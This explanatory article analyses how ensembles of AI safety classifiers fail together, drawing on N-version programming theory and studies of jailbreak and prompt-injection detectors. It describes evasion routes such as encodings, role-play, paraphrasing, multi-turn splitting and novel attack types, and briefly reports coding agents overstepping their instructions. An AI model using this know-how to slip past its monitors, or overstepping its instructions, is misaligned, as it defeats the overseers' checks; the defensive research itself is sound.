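# Correlated failures among ensembles of specialized safety classifiers

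## What is an ensemble of specialized safety classifiers?

A safety classifier is a program that checks whether an AI system's inputs or outputs are harmful. An ensemble of specialized safety classifiers is a group of these programs, each trained on a different kind of attack or harm, with a rule that combines their results into one decision. Companies mostly use such ensembles with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers also train the models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around that training, so classifiers outside the model give companies a second way to stop them.

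A *specialist* is a classifier trained to detect one type of attack or one domain of harm, such as biological weapons, while a *generalist* covers many types at once. Many generalists are *guard models*, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. A well-known example is Meta's Llama Guard, which first identifies a text as unsafe and then assigns it to a category of harm, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails for language models. An ensemble of specialists is appealing because one may catch what another misses.

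### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier can judge a prompt before the language model answers it, or a response before the user receives it. With agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, it can also judge a proposed action before it takes effect. The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the prompt, response, or action when the score reaches a chosen *threshold*.

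The software in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which directs requests among several models, uses a classifier that labels a text as benign, injection or jailbreak and attaches a confidence c. A rule with threshold θ fires when the label is injection or jailbreak and c ≥ θ. The paper's examples are θ = 0.4 for financial services and θ = 0.65 for standard use, so a prompt labeled a jailbreak with confidence 0.5 triggers the financial services rule but not the standard one.

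A *miss* is a harmful input that the classifier lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless input that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Many papers combine both errors into one number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags). When most test inputs are harmful, a classifier can have a high F1 despite many false alarms. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on a test set made up mostly of malicious prompts. StruQ had the highest F1, 0.880, but flagged 73% of the harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.886.

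Retraining a classifier can sometimes remove false alarms that changing its threshold could remove only by letting more harm through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers that stopped almost all biology questions and handed them to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained it, which cut these handoffs by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally flags harmful content and research that could be used for good or harm.

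### Types of attack

Classifiers usually catch harmful requests that are stated openly. Other attacks disguise the request. A role-play jailbreak puts it in a story where the model plays a character free of the model's usual rules. A machine-optimized suffix is a string, often gibberish to humans, that a search program has tuned to make the model comply. Encoded text puts the request into a cipher or unusual notation that the model can still read. *Prompt injection* places instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing another task, and the victim is often the user. A multi-turn attack spreads the harmful aim over several messages that each look innocent alone.

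The boundaries between these types are less clear than their names suggest. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, criticize earlier detectors for treating jailbreaks and prompt injections as the same thing or covering only one of them, and for often mistaking merely toxic text for a jailbreak. They define a jailbreak as a prompt that openly overrides the model's rules, and an injection as one that hides commands in otherwise harmless text. Hassan and colleagues emphasize concealment instead, defining a jailbreak as a prompt that does not state its harmful aim directly. A specialized classifier learns whatever its dataset's makers meant by the label, so two products called jailbreak detectors may detect rather different kinds of prompts.

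Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a *static attack*, the attacker doesn't tailor the input to the defense, while in an *adaptive attack*, the attacker optimizes the input against that particular defense.

### Dividing the work

Prompt Shields, a feature of Microsoft's Foundry platform, separately detects user prompt attacks, in which the user tries to get around the model's instructions or safety training, and document attacks, which hide instructions in third-party documents, emails or web pages. It scans user input for both types and tool responses for document attacks.

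Anthropic's biology classifiers divide the work by domain of harm instead, and the company runs similar ones for cybersecurity. Policy partly determines where a domain begins and ends. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, describes cyber safeguards that block potentially risky exchanges but allow some work on discovering vulnerabilities. A domain classifier still has to recognize its topic when an attacker disguises a request, such as by putting a question about growing a pathogen inside a role-play. In principle the disguise should not change the classifier's output, because the underlying question is the same.

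Classifiers can also differ in their inputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers stand in for a person approving each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one detector scans the files, web pages and other tool results that the agent receives for injected instructions. Another classifier evaluates the agent's proposed actions and receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the tool results so that a malicious web page can't directly influence the action classifier. It also removes the agent's prose because a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to a wrong decision.

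A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes an input. *SoK* lists several methods that use activations, including EEG-Defender and JBShield, which compare the internal features of a new input with those of jailbreak prompts.

### Combining the verdicts

Under the *any-flag rule*, the system blocks an input if at least one classifier flags it. A harmful input gets through only in a *joint miss*, when every classifier in the ensemble lets it pass. The drawback is more false alarms. If five specialists each flag 2% of harmless inputs, with no overlap, the ensemble blocks 10% of them.

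A weighted score multiplies each classifier's score by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with one threshold. BAGEL, the system that Hassan and colleagues built from nine small classifiers trained on different attack datasets, uses equal weights. Each member has its own best threshold τ, so the system first shifts the member's score p to p − τ + 0.5, which puts every threshold at 0.5. It then averages the shifted scores and compares the average with 0.5. Averaging helps keep one member's false alarm from blocking a harmless input, but it can also let through an attack that only one specialist recognizes. Suppose one of five members gives a shifted score of 0.95 and the other four give 0.2. The average is 0.35, so the input passes, although the any-flag rule would have blocked it.

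A *cascade* runs a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Claude Code's action classifier is a cascade that first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to err toward blocking, and then a slower pass with written reasoning to whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full cascade blocked only 0.4%. The cascade also misses more harmful actions, because it stops an action only if both passes flag it. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full cascade. That sample is small, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands that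 the experimenters had planted in coding sessions, while human reviewers blocked 13.6%.

An early, lightweight stage of a cascade can also make wrong decisions with high confidence. GuardChain, the cascade in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), applies fixed text patterns, then a lightweight classifier, then a neural network. On familiar jailbreaks, the lightweight classifier settled 80% of the traffic at close to its best accuracy. But it labeled unfamiliar attack strategies benign with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the neural network, which was the better model.

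The remaining option is a *router*, another classifier that reads the input and picks the specialists to judge it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one called RouteGuard, with specialists for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router can pick one specialist, several or none, and the system flags an input if any of the chosen specialists does. If the router picks none, the system treats the input as safe. The system's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the router. With the same five specialists, the system told safe from unsafe inputs with 89% accuracy using the router that Mo and colleagues trained, and 80% using the best of four conventional routers.

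### Why specialize?

Small classifiers take little compute to train and run, and they can learn from small datasets. BAGEL's nine members learned from datasets of 1,042 to 252,956 samples. Each member is a copy of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while guard models commonly have billions. Datta and Rajasekar's detectors for jailbreaks and injections, most with around 400 million parameters, run on ordinary processors and took roughly one to four hours each to train on a single graphics chip.

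Another argument for specialized classifiers is accuracy. Mo and colleagues argue that different harms need different decision boundaries, which interfere with one another inside a single model. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission has broken a rule, but nothing in the text looks like harmful content. Their results only partly support this argument. A specialist in agent safety with 0.6 billion parameters scored an F1 of 94 (out of 100) across the categories in its domain, against 83 for a generalist more than ten times its size. But the large generalist beat specialists of every size on social risks. When the task was only to separate safe from unsafe, the full RouteGuard system and the best retrained generalist tied at 89.2%, although RouteGuard led by 87% to 85% on data from sources that neither had trained on. Specializing mostly helped to identify the right category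 of harm, which matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to block.

The contrast is starker among ready-made tools. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing classifier, reports an F1 of about 0.06 for Llama Guard 3 on a test of subtle prompt injections. Prompt Guard 2, an injection specialist, caught nearly everything on injection-heavy tests but also flagged 96% of the harmless requests in a benchmark of agent tasks. An any-flag ensemble of the two would cover both kinds of harm but block at least 96% of those harmless requests.

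The most practical reason may be upkeep, since a developer can respond to a new attack by training one more specialist and leaving the others alone. Hassan and colleagues tried this by adding a tenth member to BAGEL, trained on a collection of jailbreaks that the first nine had not been trained on. F1 on that collection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 when the router picked a single member for each prompt. The gain shrank as the system averaged in more of the older members. The new member's training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the experiment is evidence about how fast an ensemble can adapt to an attack that its developers have already collected examples of. The router also needed retraining, as RouteGuard's does.

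### Defense in depth

*Defense in depth* means stacking several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and safety researchers often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. It works only if the layers fail on different inputs. Suppose ten layers each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single layer.

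That example comes from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), which examines the same condition for seven techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm and seven ways those techniques could fail. Dung and Mai judge that three of the techniques, which are easy to adopt and fit the standard way of training language models, share almost all of their failure modes. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiment.

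Researchers can directly measure how much two classifiers' misses overlap by running both on the same harmful inputs and computing the *failure correlation*, φ, which is 0 when the misses have no association and 1 when they are identical. But the ten-layer calculation also assumes that each layer can catch every type of harmful input, and designers often build specialists to catch only some types. If only one member of an ensemble handles prompt injections, an injection that gets past it may face no other effective layer.

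There is some reason to expect a low φ among specialists, because they learn from different data. But they also tend to have a lot in common. For example, all nine of BAGEL's members began as copies of Prompt Guard 2, and all five of RouteGuard's experts began as copies of the small guard model Qwen3Guard-0.6B.

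## How much does a second classifier add when failures are correlated?

Under the any-flag rule, a second classifier helps only by catching what the first one misses, and its accuracy on its own predicts this poorly. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of fixed rules and several language-model judges that screen the actions of AI agents. Adding a pack of extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but the extra rules caught no harmful action that all the judges had missed.

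### The joint miss rate

Suppose two classifiers judge the same harmful inputs. Let M₁ equal 1 when the first classifier misses an input and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ the same way for the second. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and φ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives:

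joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs, both miss 1% of them when their failures are independent (φ = 0), 4.6% at φ = 0.4, and 10% when their misses are identical (φ = 1). The second classifier therefore catches 90% of the first one's misses at φ = 0, 54% at φ = 0.4, and none at φ = 1. A φ of 0.4 is realistic, since Yang found a median of 0.43 between pairs of language-model judges. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) likewise say of language-model safeguards that positive correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it.

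They also point out that the formula holds only when both classifiers see the same input. It doesn't apply if the first layer rewrites the prompt before the second layer reads it, or if a tester writes a separate attack for each classifier and then compares the results.

The same algebra applies to false alarms, where correlation helps. If two classifiers each flag 2% of harmless inputs, an ensemble that blocks anything either one flags will block 3.96% of harmless inputs when the false alarms are independent and only 2% when they coincide completely.

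One trap in reading φ is that it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two, because a classifier can't take part in more joint misses than it has misses. Putting that limit into the formula, with p₁ as the smaller rate, gives the largest possible value, which Yang reports alongside the raw correlations:

φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

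For miss rates of 5% and 50%, φ_max is about 0.23. At that value, every attack that gets past the better classifier also gets past the worse one, so the worse one adds nothing, even though a φ of 0.23 looks close to independence. Negative values of φ are limited too. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, but never the same attack, their φ is only −0.11.

### Why independent construction still gives shared failures

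Two classifiers may miss the same inputs because they share training data or ancestry. But even classifiers built by teams with no contact would tend to share misses, for a reason that software engineers worked out in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would fail independently.

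Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x, which later writers called the *difficulty* of x. If two programs come from this population by independent random draws, the chance that both fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system receives gives:

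joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of a single program, so two programs that failed independently would both fail at a rate of (E[θ])². The actual rate is that plus the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The programs therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the effect with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. One coin landing tails is evidence that the second condition holds, just as one program failing is evidence that the input is hard.

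The argument applies to classifiers as well as programs. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy to detect, and a randomly chosen classifier misses 0.5% of these and 48% of the rest. It then misses 10% of attacks overall, and two independently chosen classifiers both miss 4.6%. This matches the figure for φ = 0.4 above, and here the correlation comes entirely from some attacks being harder to detect than others. A third classifier would lower the joint miss rate to 2.2%, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. If some attacks evade every possible classifier, adding classifiers can't lower the joint miss rate below those attacks' share of the total.

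The error from assuming independence can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Assuming independence would give 0.0034% for the pair, which is too low by a factor of about 110. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority-vote system would need to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, if each program failed on average on two in ten thousand inputs. It would need five programs if failures were independent, but seventeen with a spread of difficulty that they considered plausible.

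### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had to guess at that spread because hardly anyone had measured it. A year later, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the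 results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed. There were 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common education at one university was not the explanation.

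Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Counting only these failures, the overlap was as large as possible, but φ is only about 0.40 because the programs' unequal failure rates cap it.

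Redundancy still helped a good deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority-vote system of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that system would have failed on about one. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the development process had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their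 programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the later experiment but, as far as they could find, had never tested whether failures were independent. Many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's own data came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Two classifiers could likewise miss the same attack for different reasons, so a difference in how they work is not evidence that their misses are independent.

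Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson had counted any failure by a majority of the programs, when a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has also failed. The distinction hardly matters for safety classifiers, because classifiers that miss the same input all give the same wrong answer.

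Knight and Leveson's strongest reply was a replication by a NASA-led team that included Kelly himself. The team collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, written with a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's own experiment covered one small application, and they did not claim that N-version programming fails, only that its reliability may be lower than calculations based on independence predict.

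### When the difficulties differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is on average equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes:

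joint failure rate = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. When the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This is the best theoretical case for specialists. Training one classifier on role-play jailbreaks and another on encoded text is a direct way to make each strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues also analyze a similar setup, mainly a nuclear reactor's protection system with two channels. Either channel can trigger a shutdown, just as a flag from either classifier is enough under the any-flag rule.

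Mixing methods has some advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_Aθ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a mixed pair's joint failure rate is at most the average of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs from A may be more reliable than one from each, however different the methods are.

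It was less clear whether negative covariance ever occurs in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and say nobody could justify assuming such a correlation in a real application. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between failures.

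Measuring how much a second classifier adds takes a lot of data if the two rarely fail together. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand times, you need about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment could justify the assumption that failures are independent. Safety classifiers are easier to study because they miss far more often than flight software fails.

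### Two specialists with a shared blind spot

A hypothetical example shows the benefits and limits of negative covariance. Suppose 40% of attacks are type A, 40% are type B, and 20% are new attacks that fit neither type. One classifier specializes in type A and the other in type B. Each misses 5% of attacks of its own type, 90% of the other type, and 95% of new attacks. Within each type, their misses are independent.

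| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Specialist A misses | Specialist B misses | Both miss | Joint misses as a share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| New | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90.25% | 18.05% |
| All | 100% | 57% | 57% | 21.65% | 21.65% |

Two classifiers can have an excellent average correlation and still share a blind spot. Here, each specialist alone misses 57% of attacks. If their misses were independent overall, 32.5% of attacks would get past both, but the actual figure is 21.65%, which makes φ about −0.44. New attacks make up 83% of these joint misses. Against an attacker who sends only new attacks, adding the second specialist lowered the success rate from 95% to 90%.

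φ also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. When the set contains only types A and B, in equal numbers, the same two specialists have a φ of −0.72 and a joint miss rate of 4.5%. When it contains only new attacks, φ is 0 and the joint miss rate is 90%. A developer who tests the pair only on the attacks it was designed for would see the −0.72 and the 4.5%.

### Why diversity statistics predict accuracy poorly

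Machine learning researchers ran into a related problem when they looked for a single number that would identify good ensembles. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten such statistics, including φ, and doubted that they were much use for building ensembles in practice.

One reason is that many of the statistics, including φ, don't change if right and wrong answers are swapped. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 4.6% have a φ of 0.4, and so do two that each miss 90% and jointly miss 84.6%. Kuncheva and Whitaker give a starker example for an entropy measure, which is highest when the members are split as evenly as possible between right and wrong. If three classifiers decide by majority vote, and two are always right and one is always wrong, the vote is always right and the measure is at its maximum of 1. If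 a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, but the measure is still 1.

Many diversity statistics also partly measure accuracy. For any two classifiers, the average miss rate equals the joint miss rate plus half the rate at which they disagree. Kim (2026) uses this identity in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* to explain that weak classifiers can seem diverse because they make more errors, which leaves more room for disagreement. The two specialists above disagree on 71% of attacks. On the same attacks, two generalists that each miss 30%, with a φ of 0.4, disagree on only 25%. The generalists' misses have a much higher correlation, but their joint miss rate is lower, at 17.4% against 21.65% for the specialists.

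Kim's data come from 30 language models answering multiple-choice questions, combined in 31,900 groups of two to four. One of the statistics, the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly, was almost perfectly correlated with the models' average error rate. After Kim controlled for accuracy, the most stable remaining pattern was a modest tendency for groups with more shared errors to gain less from voting. In an experiment published in 2002, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten diversity measures had a reasonable correlation with the accuracy of a majority vote. They were not surprised that these two did, since both are indirectly tied to accuracy. One was the *double-fault* measure, the share of inputs that both classifiers get wrong, which on harmful inputs is the joint miss rate.

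*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives a more general reason not to pursue diversity for its own sake. It decomposes an ensemble's expected loss into its members' average bias (systematic error) plus their average variance (sensitivity to the particular training data), minus their diversity. Making the members more diverse can also raise their average bias and variance, in which case the ensemble may be no better.

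Most of this evidence concerns majority votes, and an any-flag ensemble behaves differently. In every group Kim tested, another member correctly answered at least one question that the group's best member got wrong. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups of three, because the other members often outvoted the one that was right. Under the any-flag rule, the others can't outvote a member that flags a harmful input, so the ensemble catches every harmful input that any member catches.

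### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of an attack. They split the joint miss rate by type of attack, as in the table above. If at least one detector is equally likely to miss every attack within a type, the covariance within that type is zero, so multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate for that type. They therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and set of operating conditions, and combining detectors with complementary strengths. Under this approach, which they call *tailored diversity*, each layer should be strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others.

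An opponent can change how often each input occurs, and all the formulas in this section average over inputs weighted by that frequency. The inputs to a flight-control program depend on the weather and the pilot's actions, which aren't chosen to make the program fail. In security, Littlewood and Strigini note, attackers control the mix of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probability, because defenders don't know what attackers will try next and attackers don't fully know the system. But once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. The mix then shifts toward the attacks that work, so a joint miss rate measured on the old mix is no longer accurate.

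Diversity can still make the hole harder to find. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an attacker who must guess a separate password for each of several servers has to repeat the work for each one, while a flaw common to all of them takes hardly more effort to exploit than a flaw in one. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini later modeled this kind of effort for computers built into other equipment in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. The easiest way past the two specialists is any attack that counts as new. Perfecting both of them on their own types would lower the average joint miss rate from 21.65% to 18.05% and improve φ from −0.44 to −0.49, but an attacker who sends only new attacks would still succeed 90% of the time.

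## What happens to an attack that fits none of the trained types?

A specialist learns to tell one type of attack from harmless text, and this training does not determine how it scores other types of attack. For a simple example, *SoK* describes early filters that block prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. These filters catch gibberish such as machine-optimized suffixes, but they miss role-play jailbreaks in fluent English, which have ordinary perplexity.

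Specialists that learn from examples have the same limitation. Suppose the training set contains attacks of type j and harmless prompts, with r harmless prompts for every attack. Let p_j(x) be the probability that a type j attack is the text x, and p₀(x) the same probability for a harmless prompt. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is:

score(x) = p_j(x) / (p_j(x) + r·p₀(x))

This formula has no term for any other type of attack. If a new attack resembles an ordinary prompt more than it resembles type j, its score is low. If it resembles neither, both terms are close to zero and the score depends on chance details of training. Several specialists can miss the same new attack because they are usually trained on similar harmless text, so p₀(x) is similar for all of them.

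A specialist may still catch a new type of attack, since different attacks often share features, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Only testing can show how often specialists catch such attacks.

### Four kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is an attack technique that appears in none of the classifiers' training sets. For a crude classifier, a known attack can become unfamiliar just by being reworded. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter made of eight fixed text patterns, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase the attacks. The share of attacks the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to reveal the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model.

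An attack can also mix types that the specialists were trained on separately. The any-flag rule still works if one component stays recognizable, but one component can hide another. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *DecipherGuard* that disguising harmful requests with encodings, rare languages and role-play templates cut Llama Guard's detection rate by 24%, to 58%. They added a layer that decodes Base64 and a simple cipher and translates other languages into English. A request in another notation would still reach Llama Guard in disguise, although a classifier on the model's output might flag the answer.

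A third possibility is the multi-turn attack. *SoK* describes some that break a harmful request into milder questions and others that gradually steer a conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss the attack, so adding more such classifiers helps little. *SoK* suggests that developers could counter the milder questions by adding them to safety training data. But the more innocent the questions are, the more often ordinary users ask them. A classifier that reads the whole conversation does better, unless the attacker spreads the questions over several conversations or accounts.

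Finally, the harm may be easy to recognize but outside every classifier's definition of what to block. In Maiorano's experiment with simple stand-in servers, the text filter stopped all the original jailbreaks and system prompt leaks, and usage limits stopped two other kinds of attack. Neither stopped outsiders from listing an agent's tools without logging in, a problem recorded in six findings.

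### The Mixture of Jailbreak Experts

In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) tested an IBM system on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. They trained four experts, each on one collection of attacks and the same pool of about 59,000 harmless prompts. The collections were 512 openly harmful requests, 1,000 attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot, 512 requests with machine-optimized suffixes, and 666 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and other sites.

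Each expert is a simple model that uses a prompt's word counts. It is either a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every word, or a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Even for the largest attack collection, there were 59 harmless prompts for every attack. At that ratio (r = 59 in the formula above), a text must be at least 59 times as probable among the expert's own attacks as among harmless prompts to reach a score of 0.5.

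The system combines the four scores with a maximum-or-average rule. If the highest score is at least 0.5, the system outputs that score. Otherwise it outputs the average of all four, which is also below 0.5 because an average can't exceed the highest score. With a threshold of 0.5, a prompt therefore passes only when all four scores are below 0.5, as under the any-flag rule.

On new prompts from the four familiar collections, the ensemble caught 90% of attacks. A single boosted-tree model trained on the pooled data caught 88%, and a single logistic regression caught 90% but with more false alarms. Cornacchia and colleagues then tried three unfamiliar datasets, and afterwards trained an extra expert on each.

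| Detector | Familiar collections | AART | AttaQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE, four experts | 90% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| MoJE, seven experts | not reported | 94% | 60% | 47% |
| Llama Guard | 36% | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 57% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Azure's jailbreak detector | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 5% | 16% | 40% | 33% |

The four experts together missed between 93% and 100% of the unfamiliar attacks, so the 95% miss rate for each specialist in the earlier two-specialist example was plausible. The 90% result on familiar attacks did not predict this. Adding experts recovered much of the loss, as adding a member did for BAGEL.

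The experiment can't show that splitting the work among specialists caused the failure. Cornacchia and colleagues did not report how the two pooled models did on the unfamiliar datasets, and those models might have failed just as badly. Llama Guard covers many harms, but it also differs from the experts in size and in how it processes text. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that its training data are not public, so it may also have trained on similar prompts.

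It is also unclear how much the new attacks differed from the trained types. The ProtectAI and Azure detectors, which are built to detect attack techniques, caught almost nothing in the unfamiliar datasets, while the two classifiers for harmful content did better there than on the familiar collections. This suggests that the new prompts were mostly harmful requests with little disguise. One of the four experts had trained on openly harmful requests, so part of the failure may be that word counts don't generalize to requests with different wording.

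### Holding out datasets and attack types

A cleaner test is to leave one dataset out of training and then measure detection on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 17 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts, using a probe trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

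Results on individual datasets varied widely. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in agents' tool results, though it hadn't been trained on any of them. A probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama probe caught only 43%.

One likely reason is that probes partly learn what each dataset looks like. Another classifier, given the same activations, could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. If a dataset contains only attacks, a probe can label its prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset's style. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this kind of problem, and none improved accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points.

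Fomin also held out whole types of attack from training. Accuracy on openly harmful requests fell to 45%, from 71% when only one dataset at a time was held out. Accuracy on jailbreaks and on *indirect* injections, which attackers hide in documents or tool results, fell by only about one point, to 70% and 62%. The probe therefore recognized most of these attacks without training on the datasets Fomin had assigned to their type, and training on other datasets of the same type had hardly helped. The jailbreak test did not hold out every jailbreak, because two mixed datasets that contain some were not in the held-out group.

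These probes are generalists because they were trained on many attack types at once. Fomin compares a probe with two ready-made tools, a setup closer to an ensemble of specialists. The probe's figures below again come from held-out datasets, at a strict threshold.

| Type of input | Prompt Guard 2 flags | Llama Guard flags | Probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
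| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

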